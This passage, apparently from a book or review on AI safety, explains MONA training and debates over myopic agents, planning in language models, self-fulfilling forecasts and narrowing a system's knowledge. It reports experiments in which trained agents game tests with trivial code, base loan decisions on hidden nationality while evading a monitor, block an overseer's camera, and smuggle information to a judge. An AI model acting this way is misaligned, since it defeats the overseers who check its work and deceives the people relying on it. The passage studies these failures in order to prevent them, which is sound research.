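| Ordinary RL | rᵢ + E[γ × rᵢ₊₁ + γ² × rᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−i) × r_T] |
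| MONA | rᵢ + Aᵢ |

MONA sets the discount factor γ to 0 and replaces all later rewards with the overseer's approval. Both ordinary RL and MONA can produce an agent that acts with the future in mind. In ordinary RL, this foresight comes from real results, whether or not anyone understands why the actions worked, while under MONA it comes from what the overseer expects.

Suppose the vaccine system works in two steps. It designs a laboratory test for candidate vaccines, then picks a candidate. The reward is that candidate's score on the test. The overseer can tell whether a test is valid but is a poor judge of how demanding it is.

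| Test the system designs | Overseer's score for the test | Candidate's score on the test | Total under ordinary RL (γ = 1) | What counts at step 1 under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Lenient | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Ordinary RL favours the lenient test because it makes the next step easy, while MONA favours the demanding one. The overseer gives the same scores in both cases, and she does not have to notice that a lenient test could be part of a plan.

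Farquhar and colleagues would call the lenient plan multi-step reward hacking. An agent does this when it earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Single-step reward hacking is one undesired action that earns a high reward, such as writing a report that flatters the overseer. MONA does not address single-step hacks. In announcing the method, Farquhar and colleagues argue that these are less dangerous, because one action has less effect on the world and gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with its evaluation. A long series of actions can also lead to situations that no human has seen, where an overseer's judgement is of little use.

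MONA builds on two older ideas. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would choose actions by whether an overseer would approve of them, not by their results. Process supervision, which Uesato and colleagues studied in 2022 on mathematical word problems, scores each step of a model's work. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Daniel Filan in 2025, in episode 43 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that some people had originally used "process supervision" to mean exactly MONA, but that the term now usually means scoring each step and training the model to increase the sum of the scores. Under that kind of training, the vaccine system would still choose the lenient test.

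### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Let sᵢ be the state of the world that the action aᵢ directly affects. That state affects the next one, and so on:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → s_T.

Each state also affects the reward at its own step. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts in its objective. Their theorem compares the two methods at step i:

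| Method | Variables the agent has an incentive to control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Every state and reward from step i to step T |
| MONA | sᵢ, rᵢ and Aᵢ only |

The proof consists of following the arrows. Under ordinary RL, every later state lies on a path to a reward that counts, but under MONA only the rewards rᵢ and Aᵢ count, and no path to them passes through a later state.

Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, so it can gain by misleading her about its present action, but not by arranging to mislead her later. The theorem also requires that the approval not depend on later states. If the overseer waited to see what happened before giving her approval, the agent would again have an incentive to influence those states.

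The theorem is about what training rewards. A trained network might still plan further ahead even if training doesn't reward doing so, a worry Richard Ngo raised about myopic training in 2020.

### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings they designed to bring out multi-step hacks. In each of the two settings that used a language model, both methods trained on the same step-by-step scores, so any difference in results came from whether later rewards could strengthen earlier actions.

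In one setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, solved short programming problems. For each problem, it wrote ten tests and then the code. A separate copy of the model, which stayed fixed during training, scored whether the tests were valid and correct but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement through training.

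The researchers trained ten agents with each method. The ordinary agents earned more reward but wrote worse code, as measured by thorough tests that they never saw in training. After about 500 training steps, one ordinary agent had to write a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agents often wrote one test ten times and a program that always gave the same answer.

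Filan asked Lindner why the MONA agents did not also write trivial tests. A trivial test is correct, so it should score as high as a thorough one. Lindner thought the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, despite its instructions, much as a human would find ten identical tests odd. He said the team had not tried scoring tests for correctness alone.

In the vaccine example, MONA requires the overseer to score the lenient test lower than the demanding one, even if she does not detect the hack. If she gave both 0.8, MONA would not train the agent towards either, and the agent's choice would depend on habits from its earlier training. If she slightly preferred the lenient test, perhaps because it was cheaper, MONA would train the agent to choose it.

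### Deciding on loans

The same Gemini model also reviewed invented loan applications. It summarized each application, then decided whether to accept or reject it from the summary alone. Another copy of the model acted as a monitor, reading the summary and subtracting points for any mention of the applicant's nationality, including indirect hints.

The researchers constructed the data so that nationality would be tempting to use. An applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) pointed to the right decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality did so 100 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

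0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents reached roughly this limit and the ordinary agents exceeded it. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed. The ordinary agents' decisions had come to depend on nationality, although the monitor flagged almost nothing.

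The monitor's penalty does not seem to explain why the ordinary agents kept quiet about nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned points. The agents still did not mention it, and their decisions still depended on it. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that RL built on this reluctance. If so, developers cannot trust a monitor that flags nothing just because they never trained against it.

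### Blocking a camera

The remaining setting is a small grid, based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong, which let the researchers study plans of many steps. An agent has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But there are two boxes, and the agent can use one to block the camera's view and then push both into the hole. If the agent honestly pushes in one box in 10 moves, it earns 0.90 points. If it blocks the camera and pushes in both in 25 moves, it earns 1.75.

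To produce the approval, the researchers calculated how well an agent that always behaved as intended would do from each position. They then varied how many moves ahead the agent optimised and how much random error they added to the approval. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one move at a time pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, agents blocked the camera more often. With very noisy approval, a one-move agent often failed at the task, but an agent with a somewhat longer horizon performed well without blocking the camera. The horizon at which hacking started depended on how many moves the hack took, which real designers would not know.

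To test whether MONA worked only because its agents never came across the hack, the researchers started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to produce collusion, with the agents taking turns to win at low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but did not settle on one, so the experiment could not show whether MONA helps.

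### Why approval must not depend on results

An overseer could try to improve her forecasts by checking them. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model, not updated by training, read each summary and made the decision. The score for its decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still optimised one step at a time and could not cooperate with its future self, because the frozen copy made the decision.

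Reward hacking returned anyway, and changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decisions. Under this arrangement, a summary earns approval whenever it leads the frozen model to the right answer. Summaries that somehow convey nationality do this best, so the agent learned to pass that information to the frozen model.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

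| Source of approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer forecasts how she would finish the task herself | The agent learns only plans that she could carry out |
| The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent may make a bad action look good |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, does this for her | The forecaster may foresee the high reward from a hack and not mention the hack |
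| The overseer finishes the task and uses the result | The agent may steer her into completing a hack without realising it |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator can earn approval |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | This is ordinary RL |

They expect the overseer's own forecast of an action's usefulness to be the right choice in many cases, and they treat the scores in their language-model experiments as such forecasts. They are less consistent about prediction markets, which their announcement lists as an acceptable source of approval.

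Filan pointed out that more foresight can make an overseer less safe. If she does not foresee that a hack will lead to a high reward, she gives it no extra approval. If she foresees both the reward and how the agent will get it, she can reject the plan. But if she foresees only the reward, she may approve the hack. For example, the vaccine system might propose hiring a contractor to run its trial. The overseer may correctly predict that the contractor will report success, because the contract pays for that, but be unable to tell that it will leave out the volunteers who fell ill. She would then approve the proposal, and training would make the system more likely to hire such contractors.

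Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially with a prediction market in which some traders understand the hack. He thought it unlikely when a person just imagines what will follow. He also said he had no general method for designing approval that avoids it. The risk seems greatest for tasks that involve delegation, where people often judge a plan by its promised result.

### An overseer that has to learn

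In the camera setting, the approval came from a calculation of how a perfectly behaved agent would do. Real overseers have no such calculation. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the calculation with an overseer that learns from examples. This overseer consists of two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the difference between the two probabilities.

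| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary RL and for calculated approval come from data that the original researchers released, so they do not independently replicate the experiment. Only the results for learned overseers are new, and they come from a very small pilot, with runs of 768 to 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. Heath ran most configurations only once.

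Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. The 0 per cent hacking rate with the learned overseer might mean that MONA works with imperfect approval, or that the approval was too weak to teach the agent anything. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task or to block the camera. The pilot shows that a low hacking rate is weak evidence of safety unless the agent can also do its task.

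### How much the overseer has to know

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can do better than imitation. In their proof, the approval for an action is the total future reward that an expert would earn if she took over after it. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. It can always pick the action the expert would take, so it never does worse than she would, and it does better whenever another action has a higher total. If the expert acts perfectly, the agent does too. The result assumes that the approval is exactly right and that training finds the best action every time.

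Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a more pessimistic theorem in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. It applies to any agent that scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. If the agent scores action a above action b in some situation, then for any task of two or more steps and any number M, there is a world in which the agent earns 0 and the best plan earns at least M. For example, if a leads to a dead end and b leads to a reward of M on the next step, the agent picks a and earns 0.

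The theorem makes no assumption about how much foresight the scores contain, whereas MONA's approval is supposed to supply foresight. But the theorem still applies to a MONA agent whose overseer misjudges an early step. Under the two theorems, an agent's performance can range from perfect to complete failure, depending on how well the overseer ranks actions whose benefits come much later.

Wang and colleagues also ran experiments in which a language model with 8 billion parameters answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts. When the model chose the move with the best immediate score at each step, its accuracy fell quickly as questions required more moves, and it rarely recovered from an early mistake. Keeping several high-scoring paths open helped only a little, while simulating where each move would lead helped much more. This finding is awkward for MONA, because an overseer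 who based her approval on simulated results would be moving down Farquhar and colleagues' list towards ordinary RL.

### Good plans that nobody would approve

Even a careful overseer will reject some excellent actions because she cannot see why they are good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, since no overseer would have predicted its value.

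Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example made MONA look worse than it is. Sedol did not dismiss the move, and commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand it fairly well. Some opening moves that Go programs have discovered would be harder to approve, because they look bad until someone follows the game for another ten moves or so. Filan suggested a direct test in which researchers would train a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, then measure how far it surpassed the amateur.

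Lindner expected such a program to miss some exceptional moves but still become much better than any human. He also gave the example of research, where he often recognises a student's proposal as a great idea he would not have had himself. An agent that learned from his approval could therefore become a better researcher than he is. This seems right for proposals that an expert can assess by reading them, but it is less clear for a strange vaccine design whose merits would show only after two years of trials.

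The value of these lost discoveries depends on how far designers trust the reward. In Go, the reward is exactly what they want, so a winning plan is good even if it baffles them. When the reward is a proxy, a baffling plan with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because people could usually detect and correct their hacks. They intended it for systems well beyond human ability, and for special cases in which even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

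One example in the MONA paper is an agent that learns to make money online by sending ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then penalise the agent for the scanner's warnings in ordinary RL, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would get no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer saw some reason to approve of it.

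### Choosing the size of a step

MONA does not restrict what the agent does within one step. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote code that checked for each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This takes only one step, so MONA does not discourage it. The experiment's penalty for long programs did discourage it, because a list of special cases is longer than a real solution. Designers have to find such remedies case by case.

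They also have to decide how much the agent may do before the overseer judges it. If a step of the vaccine project were a whole clinical trial, the agent could hide a lot inside it. But if each step were a single sentence of the trial plan, the overseer would have to make an enormous number of judgements and might not see what the plan was leading to. Lindner advised choosing the largest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people could not undo. For a research agent, this might mean assessing its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

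A shorter horizon does not always give a worse agent. Farquhar and colleagues describe a simple decision problem in which an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that optimises two steps ahead falls into a trap and loses 91. An agent with a short horizon can also stumble into a multi-step hack if each step towards it looks good at the time. They consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for hacks, but because it can happen, they cannot prove that MONA prevents multi-step hacks.

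In the comments on the announcement, a reader asked how MONA would apply to an agent that uses a computer, and whether the agent would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but useful. For example, if the task was to book a table and the overseer carelessly approved a click on the restaurant's menu, she could approve going back at the next step and then clicking on the booking link. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click before judging it, which he thought was mostly safe and likely to prevent many simple errors.

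Each language-model experiment had only two steps, and the camera grid was only four squares wide. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but had not managed to, partly because the agents available when the project began were too weak to explore sensible strategies. He thought better models and training methods had since made such demonstrations much easier. Farquhar and colleagues think systems far beyond human ability may need very short steps to be safe, but they do not know how short.

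## Whether short-sighted training produces a short-sighted system

MONA's theorem describes what training rewards. To conclude that the trained system is safe, one also has to assume that a system trained only on immediate reward will pursue only immediate reward. This assumption can fail if the system learns to plan further ahead than its rewards require, or if the immediate reward itself depends on distant events.

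### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training agents on immediate approval makes training much harder and adds little safety. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer only has to recognise a good result, and the training algorithm identifies which earlier actions led to it. With immediate approval, the overseer has to judge in advance which actions will lead to good results. AlphaGo's designers needed only a program that could determine who had won. Ngo thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of every move beforehand.

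The same problem arises with small actions. Suppose the vaccine system emails a supplier. Under ordinary RL, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0 and reward the system when a helpful reply comes. Under myopic training, she has to judge the email when the system sends it. She could instead wait to see the outcome and then approve or disapprove of each action, which Ngo called "semi-myopia". But reward hacking returned in the MONA experiments when approval depended on results.

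Ngo also showed that approval and reward are interchangeable in principle. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. An ordinary agent with discount factor γ will have the same best behaviour as the myopic one if its reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next situation).

In the earlier example, the vaccine system designs a test and then picks a candidate to take it. With γ = 1, the conversion gives:

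| Test the system designs | Approval of the test | Best score available at step 2 | Converted reward at step 1 | Total over both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Lenient | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Ordinary RL favoured the lenient test on the original scores but favours the demanding test on the converted ones, because the subtraction cancels whatever the system would gain by making the next step easy. The conversion also works in reverse. If designers knew the perfect reward, the perfect approval for an action would be the total reward that action leads to when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

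Ngo's argument about thinking relies on this second conversion. Suppose the overseer's approval of each experiment equals the health benefit it will eventually bring. A system that can predict this benefit will score best, and predicting it means planning years ahead. The same kind of thinking earns high scores under both methods, so myopic training gives no particular reason to expect myopic thinking.

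Ngo doubted that myopic training would prevent manipulation either. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in enough detail to see why it will sell, her forecast exposes her to the propaganda. If she can't predict in that much detail, he thought, she also couldn't approve making the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them. This argument seems stronger for an overseer that simulates the agent's future output than for a person, who can judge an opening paragraph without imagining the text of the last chapter.

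### Errors in approval and errors in reward

Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, accepted that myopic training is a handicap when people can specify rewards correctly, that perfect approval can be turned into perfect reward, and that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. He still defended the method because real feedback is never perfect. He argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring outcome, while a small error in approval probably won't. An agent rewarded for collecting berries might get more of them by taking over the world. But an overseer who approves of actions she expects to produce berries would still disapprove of an attempted takeover when she saw one.

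Ngo replied that an overseer who noticed the attempt could just as easily penalise it under ordinary RL. Shah answered that people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards. He cited a boat-racing agent that learned to go round in circles for points, which no human judging its individual actions would have approved. Ngo thought this advantage was limited to tasks where people already know what the agent should do. He expected the usual problems with rewarding results to return when training an agent to find new strategies, because the overseer would have to judge actions by predicting their results.

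Another participant pointed out that a takeover would require the overseer to approve many actions that together formed one dangerous plan. Ngo did not think this helped much, because the overseer would judge every action by the same question of where it leads.

By the end, Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that their disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they plausibly could if the overseer stayed more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. MONA's programming experiment gives his view some support, although its agent started as a copy of the model that judged it.

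### A myopic system that imitates a far-sighted one

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Evan Hubinger looks for a natural class of agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never have a reason to deceive anyone. His best guess is an agent that cares only about its next action and not about the consequences. Developers would build tools to check whether a network belongs to this class, use them before the network became capable of deception, and make sure that further training kept it in the class.

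Such an agent could still do long-term work if its goal was to give the answer that a trusted, far-sighted process would give. Hubinger's example of such a process is HCH, the imaginary tree of people who consult copies of themselves. If HCH would design a two-year vaccine trial, the agent has to reason about those two years to produce the same design. But what happens afterwards does not affect whether its answer matches HCH's, so it would gain nothing by acquiring power or deceiving its developers.

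Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this first step was the hard part. He assumed that an AI able to make the world safe would have to do something like design a molecular machine that has good effects over hours and days. That work is far-sighted, whatever the system doing it looks like inside. Yudkowsky endorsed another commenter's restatement of this as a kind of conservation law: if an AI's plans succeed in producing particular distant effects, the AI must have reasoned about distant effects.

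Hubinger agreed with the law but denied that a system that reasons about distant effects must also be trying to bring them about. For example, someone who bets on a chess champion's next move may have to think as far ahead as the champion does, but a correct guess wins the bet even if the champion loses the game.

A commenter, dxu, drawing on their understanding of Yudkowsky's views, replied that useful planning and deception come from the same sort of reasoning. A copy accurate enough to plan well would therefore also deceive people whenever the original would. Hubinger's solution was to choose an original that doesn't deceive. Developers couldn't run HCH itself, because it would need far too much computation.

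Training might produce the wrong goal even if the system being imitated is a good one. Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't end up with HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do long-term planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that imitation training alone would most likely produce a system with some other goal that happened to fit the training data. His plan relies on the inspection tools to prevent this, and he guessed that building them would be the hardest step.

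Yudkowsky also expected the copies to be imperfect, and thought they would become deadly if people scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. He expected accurate copies to arrive many years too late. Hubinger conceded that HCH was probably not capable enough and that developers would need a more powerful objective. He cited LCDT, a decision rule under which an agent assumes that its choices cannot influence other agents, as evidence that a safe imitator can exist. The commenter Joe Collman thought this rule would remove the bad incentives but leave the agent too broken to be useful.

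To make his case, Hubinger would need a process that is safe and capable enough to be worth copying, and a way to produce a system whose only goal is to match it. Yudkowsky would need to show that a system which reasons about distant effects to match an answer will tend to start pursuing those effects. Neither showed this in the exchange.

### Planning in models that predict the next word

Language models provide some evidence on whether short-sighted training produces a short-sighted system. Pretraining looks extremely short-sighted because it scores a model on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the calculations the network makes at one token remain available when it predicts later ones. Training therefore adjusts those calculations to improve the later predictions too.

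Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested two explanations of how networks come to prepare for later words. Under the first, which they call pre-caching, a network may do work that is useless for predicting the current word but helps with later ones. Under the second, which they call breadcrumbs, the work that best predicts the current word may happen to help with later ones too. To tell these apart, they trained some networks "myopically", so that errors on later words could not change earlier calculations.

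They first made up a numerical task that was very hard to do without preparation. Ordinary networks had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic ones had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. A program that always answered zero would score 1.26. They then trained small networks of the GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, on ordinary text:

| Network | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
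| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier words | 5.33 |

The myopic network was not trained to prepare for later words, yet it got about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier ones. In a model of this size, most of the useful information seems to be breadcrumbs, which are computed to predict the current word and also help with later ones. Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching, or computing information specifically for later words, mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

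*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a clearer case of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the wording in the middle of the line changed to lead up to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote 25 other poems, and it ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some.

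Other models plan less. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. The study gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Even that model seldom shaped a whole line of verse around its rhyme.

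*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also finds a trend with model size. In Gemma-3 models, the researchers could predict the rhyme more accurately from the network's state at the line break than from its state one word later. The gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Hanna and Ameisen warn that being able to read a future word from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

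So training that scores one word at a time can produce planning over a whole line. But the plan for "rabbit" ends with the couplet, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the model was trying to affect what the reader did next. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that RL may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In pretraining, the correct word replaces each mistaken prediction before the model predicts the next one, so a bad plan does little damage.

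### How patient models' choices are

Researchers have also given language models the questions that psychologists use to measure patience in people. Psychologists usually describe human answers with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after D days, and a larger k means less patience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, report a k of about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for language models. At these rates, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now to a person and at least $67 to a model. Training on one word at a time therefore hasn't made the models' choices impatient.

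These preferences are not very consistent, however. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, which only the first option could meet, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters still chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones chose sensibly at least 95 per cent of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that most models' choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones don't follow the pattern that discounting predicts.

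A patient answer to a question about money may reflect the financial advice in a model's training data, so it is weak evidence that the model has long-term goals of its own. An impatient answer is equally weak evidence that it has none.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A system that optimizes only its present reward can still gain by changing the distant future, if that reward depends on what happens then. Forecasting is the standard example. Suppose a system forecasts the chance that a vaccine trial will recruit enough volunteers, and the health agency publishes the forecast. People are more willing to join a trial they expect to go ahead, so suppose that if the published forecast is p, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p.

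The agency scores the forecast with a penalty equal to the square of its error. If the trial fills, the penalty is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p². When a forecast has no effect on events, the lowest expected penalty comes from giving the true probability. Here the forecast does have an effect:

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
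| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50 per cent forecast is accurate, and it has the worst expected score. The system scores best by announcing that the trial is certain to fill or certain to fail, which makes the outcome easier to predict. It can prefer these answers without any interest in vaccines or later forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, for every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty in ordinary forecasting, there are cases in which the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate even though an accurate one exists.

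Training on past data does not directly reward such influence, because the outcomes have already happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes how the behaviour could appear anyway. A model might learn to search through possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score, and then do the same after deployment, when its predictions do affect events. The behaviour could also arise if developers produced the model by a process other than the usual small adjustments to its parameters.

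One remedy is to ask for a separate prediction for each way people might respond to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. A forecast of many cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which results in few cases. A forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the responses it covers, so a designer has to know in advance which responses to include.

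### Long-term incentives that return through selection

Designers can also bring back long-term incentives by accident when they choose between several trained systems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
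|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next step. The discount factor was 0, so a truly myopic agent should always defect. Agents trained with a standard RL algorithm almost always defected.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward and discount factor stayed the same, but the agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Selection therefore keeps the cooperators, although each agent's own training favours defection.

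Cooperation can also arise without selection between agents. Q-learning, a common algorithm, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, also with a discount factor of 0. It estimated the value of each move from the rewards that followed it, without accounting for the previous move. The agent tended to repeat its previous move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for −0.5. Cooperation could therefore look about as good as defection.

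Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that one agent's investment benefited another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although it still reached 20 per cent in some small populations.

The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation, where a system recommended news articles and scored well by predicting which ones users would click. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster, even when the systems were moved between environments.

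A health agency could create the same incentive without a special algorithm. Suppose it trains ten vaccine systems on daily approval, runs them for six months and keeps the one with the best results. If one system spends its early weeks winning over the staff who score its work, the agency may well choose that one, even though no daily reward favoured a six-month plan.

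## Narrow domains: leaving out dangerous knowledge and skills

Domain restriction limits the subjects a system knows about or the tasks it can carry out. It targets the fourth premise of the argument for danger, that the system has the knowledge and abilities to gain power. For example, a vaccine system would need to know something about people to spend its early weeks winning over the staff who score its work. If its designers had left that knowledge out, it couldn't carry out this plan, however far ahead it looked.

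Researchers have proposed withholding quite different things, and each choice addresses a different danger.

| What designers withhold | Main danger it addresses | What a vaccine system would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about dangerous technologies | Misuse by people | Knowledge that could help someone make a virus more harmful |
| Models of human minds | The system's own plans, especially deception | Any idea of how a reviewer will react to a report |
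| Everything outside science and engineering | The system's own plans | Knowledge of people, politics, money and its own position |

### Leaving out people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons to build advanced systems that do not model people. The main one is that modelling people makes a system's work harder to check. Suppose half of the plans a vaccine system produces are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the system's knowledge is limited to vaccines, its bad plans have ordinary flaws, and reviewers might approve 20 per cent of them. An approved plan is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82 per cent. If the system has also learned what reviewers like, they might approve 80 per cent of its bad plans, and the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53 per cent.

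Keeping a system ignorant of people does not completely remove this problem. If developers fix the system each time reviewers reject a plan, they gradually select for systems whose mistakes reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a system that searches for plans its reviewers will like.

They also worry that a bug could reverse the sign of a system's goal. If that happened, they would prefer the goal to be something abstract, such as solving puzzles, rather than something that refers to human preferences. A system that predicts people well is also close to one that manipulates them, so a small design error might turn the first into the second.

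But designers would find it hard to keep a system ignorant of people. Even the statement of a task contains information about them, because a transport network is for people to use and a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. A system that cannot work out what people mean also needs very exact instructions, so the health agency would have to list every side effect it considered unacceptable. If people inspect the system's reasoning and correct it, training may teach the system about its inspectors, so designers might have to give up this useful safety check to keep it ignorant.

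In 2020 Evan Hubinger described a broader restriction called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that examine its internals to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. A system that had never learned about people would be much worse at tricking them.

Hubinger did not think this was enough. A STEM system that searched hard enough for solutions could still have reason to gain resources, so its safety would depend on it never considering the world outside its problems. It might also design a second system that did consider that world. He also suggested checking that the network contained no mesa-optimiser, or that any mesa-optimiser in it was myopic. Another drawback he saw was that the system's discoveries might make dangerous AI easier to build, while it could not help with research on making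 AI safe, which involves thinking about people.

STEM AI keeps much of the knowledge that a developer worried about misuse would remove. A STEM system for vaccine work would know a lot of virology but nothing about politicians, while that developer might remove the dangerous virology from a chatbot and leave in what it knows about politicians.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this for models whose parameters anyone can download. Developers cannot recall such a model, and users can train it further, which often undoes safety measures that developers added after the main training. The filter worked in three steps:

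1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 per cent of the documents had too few of them to raise concern and stayed in.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the unwanted subject.

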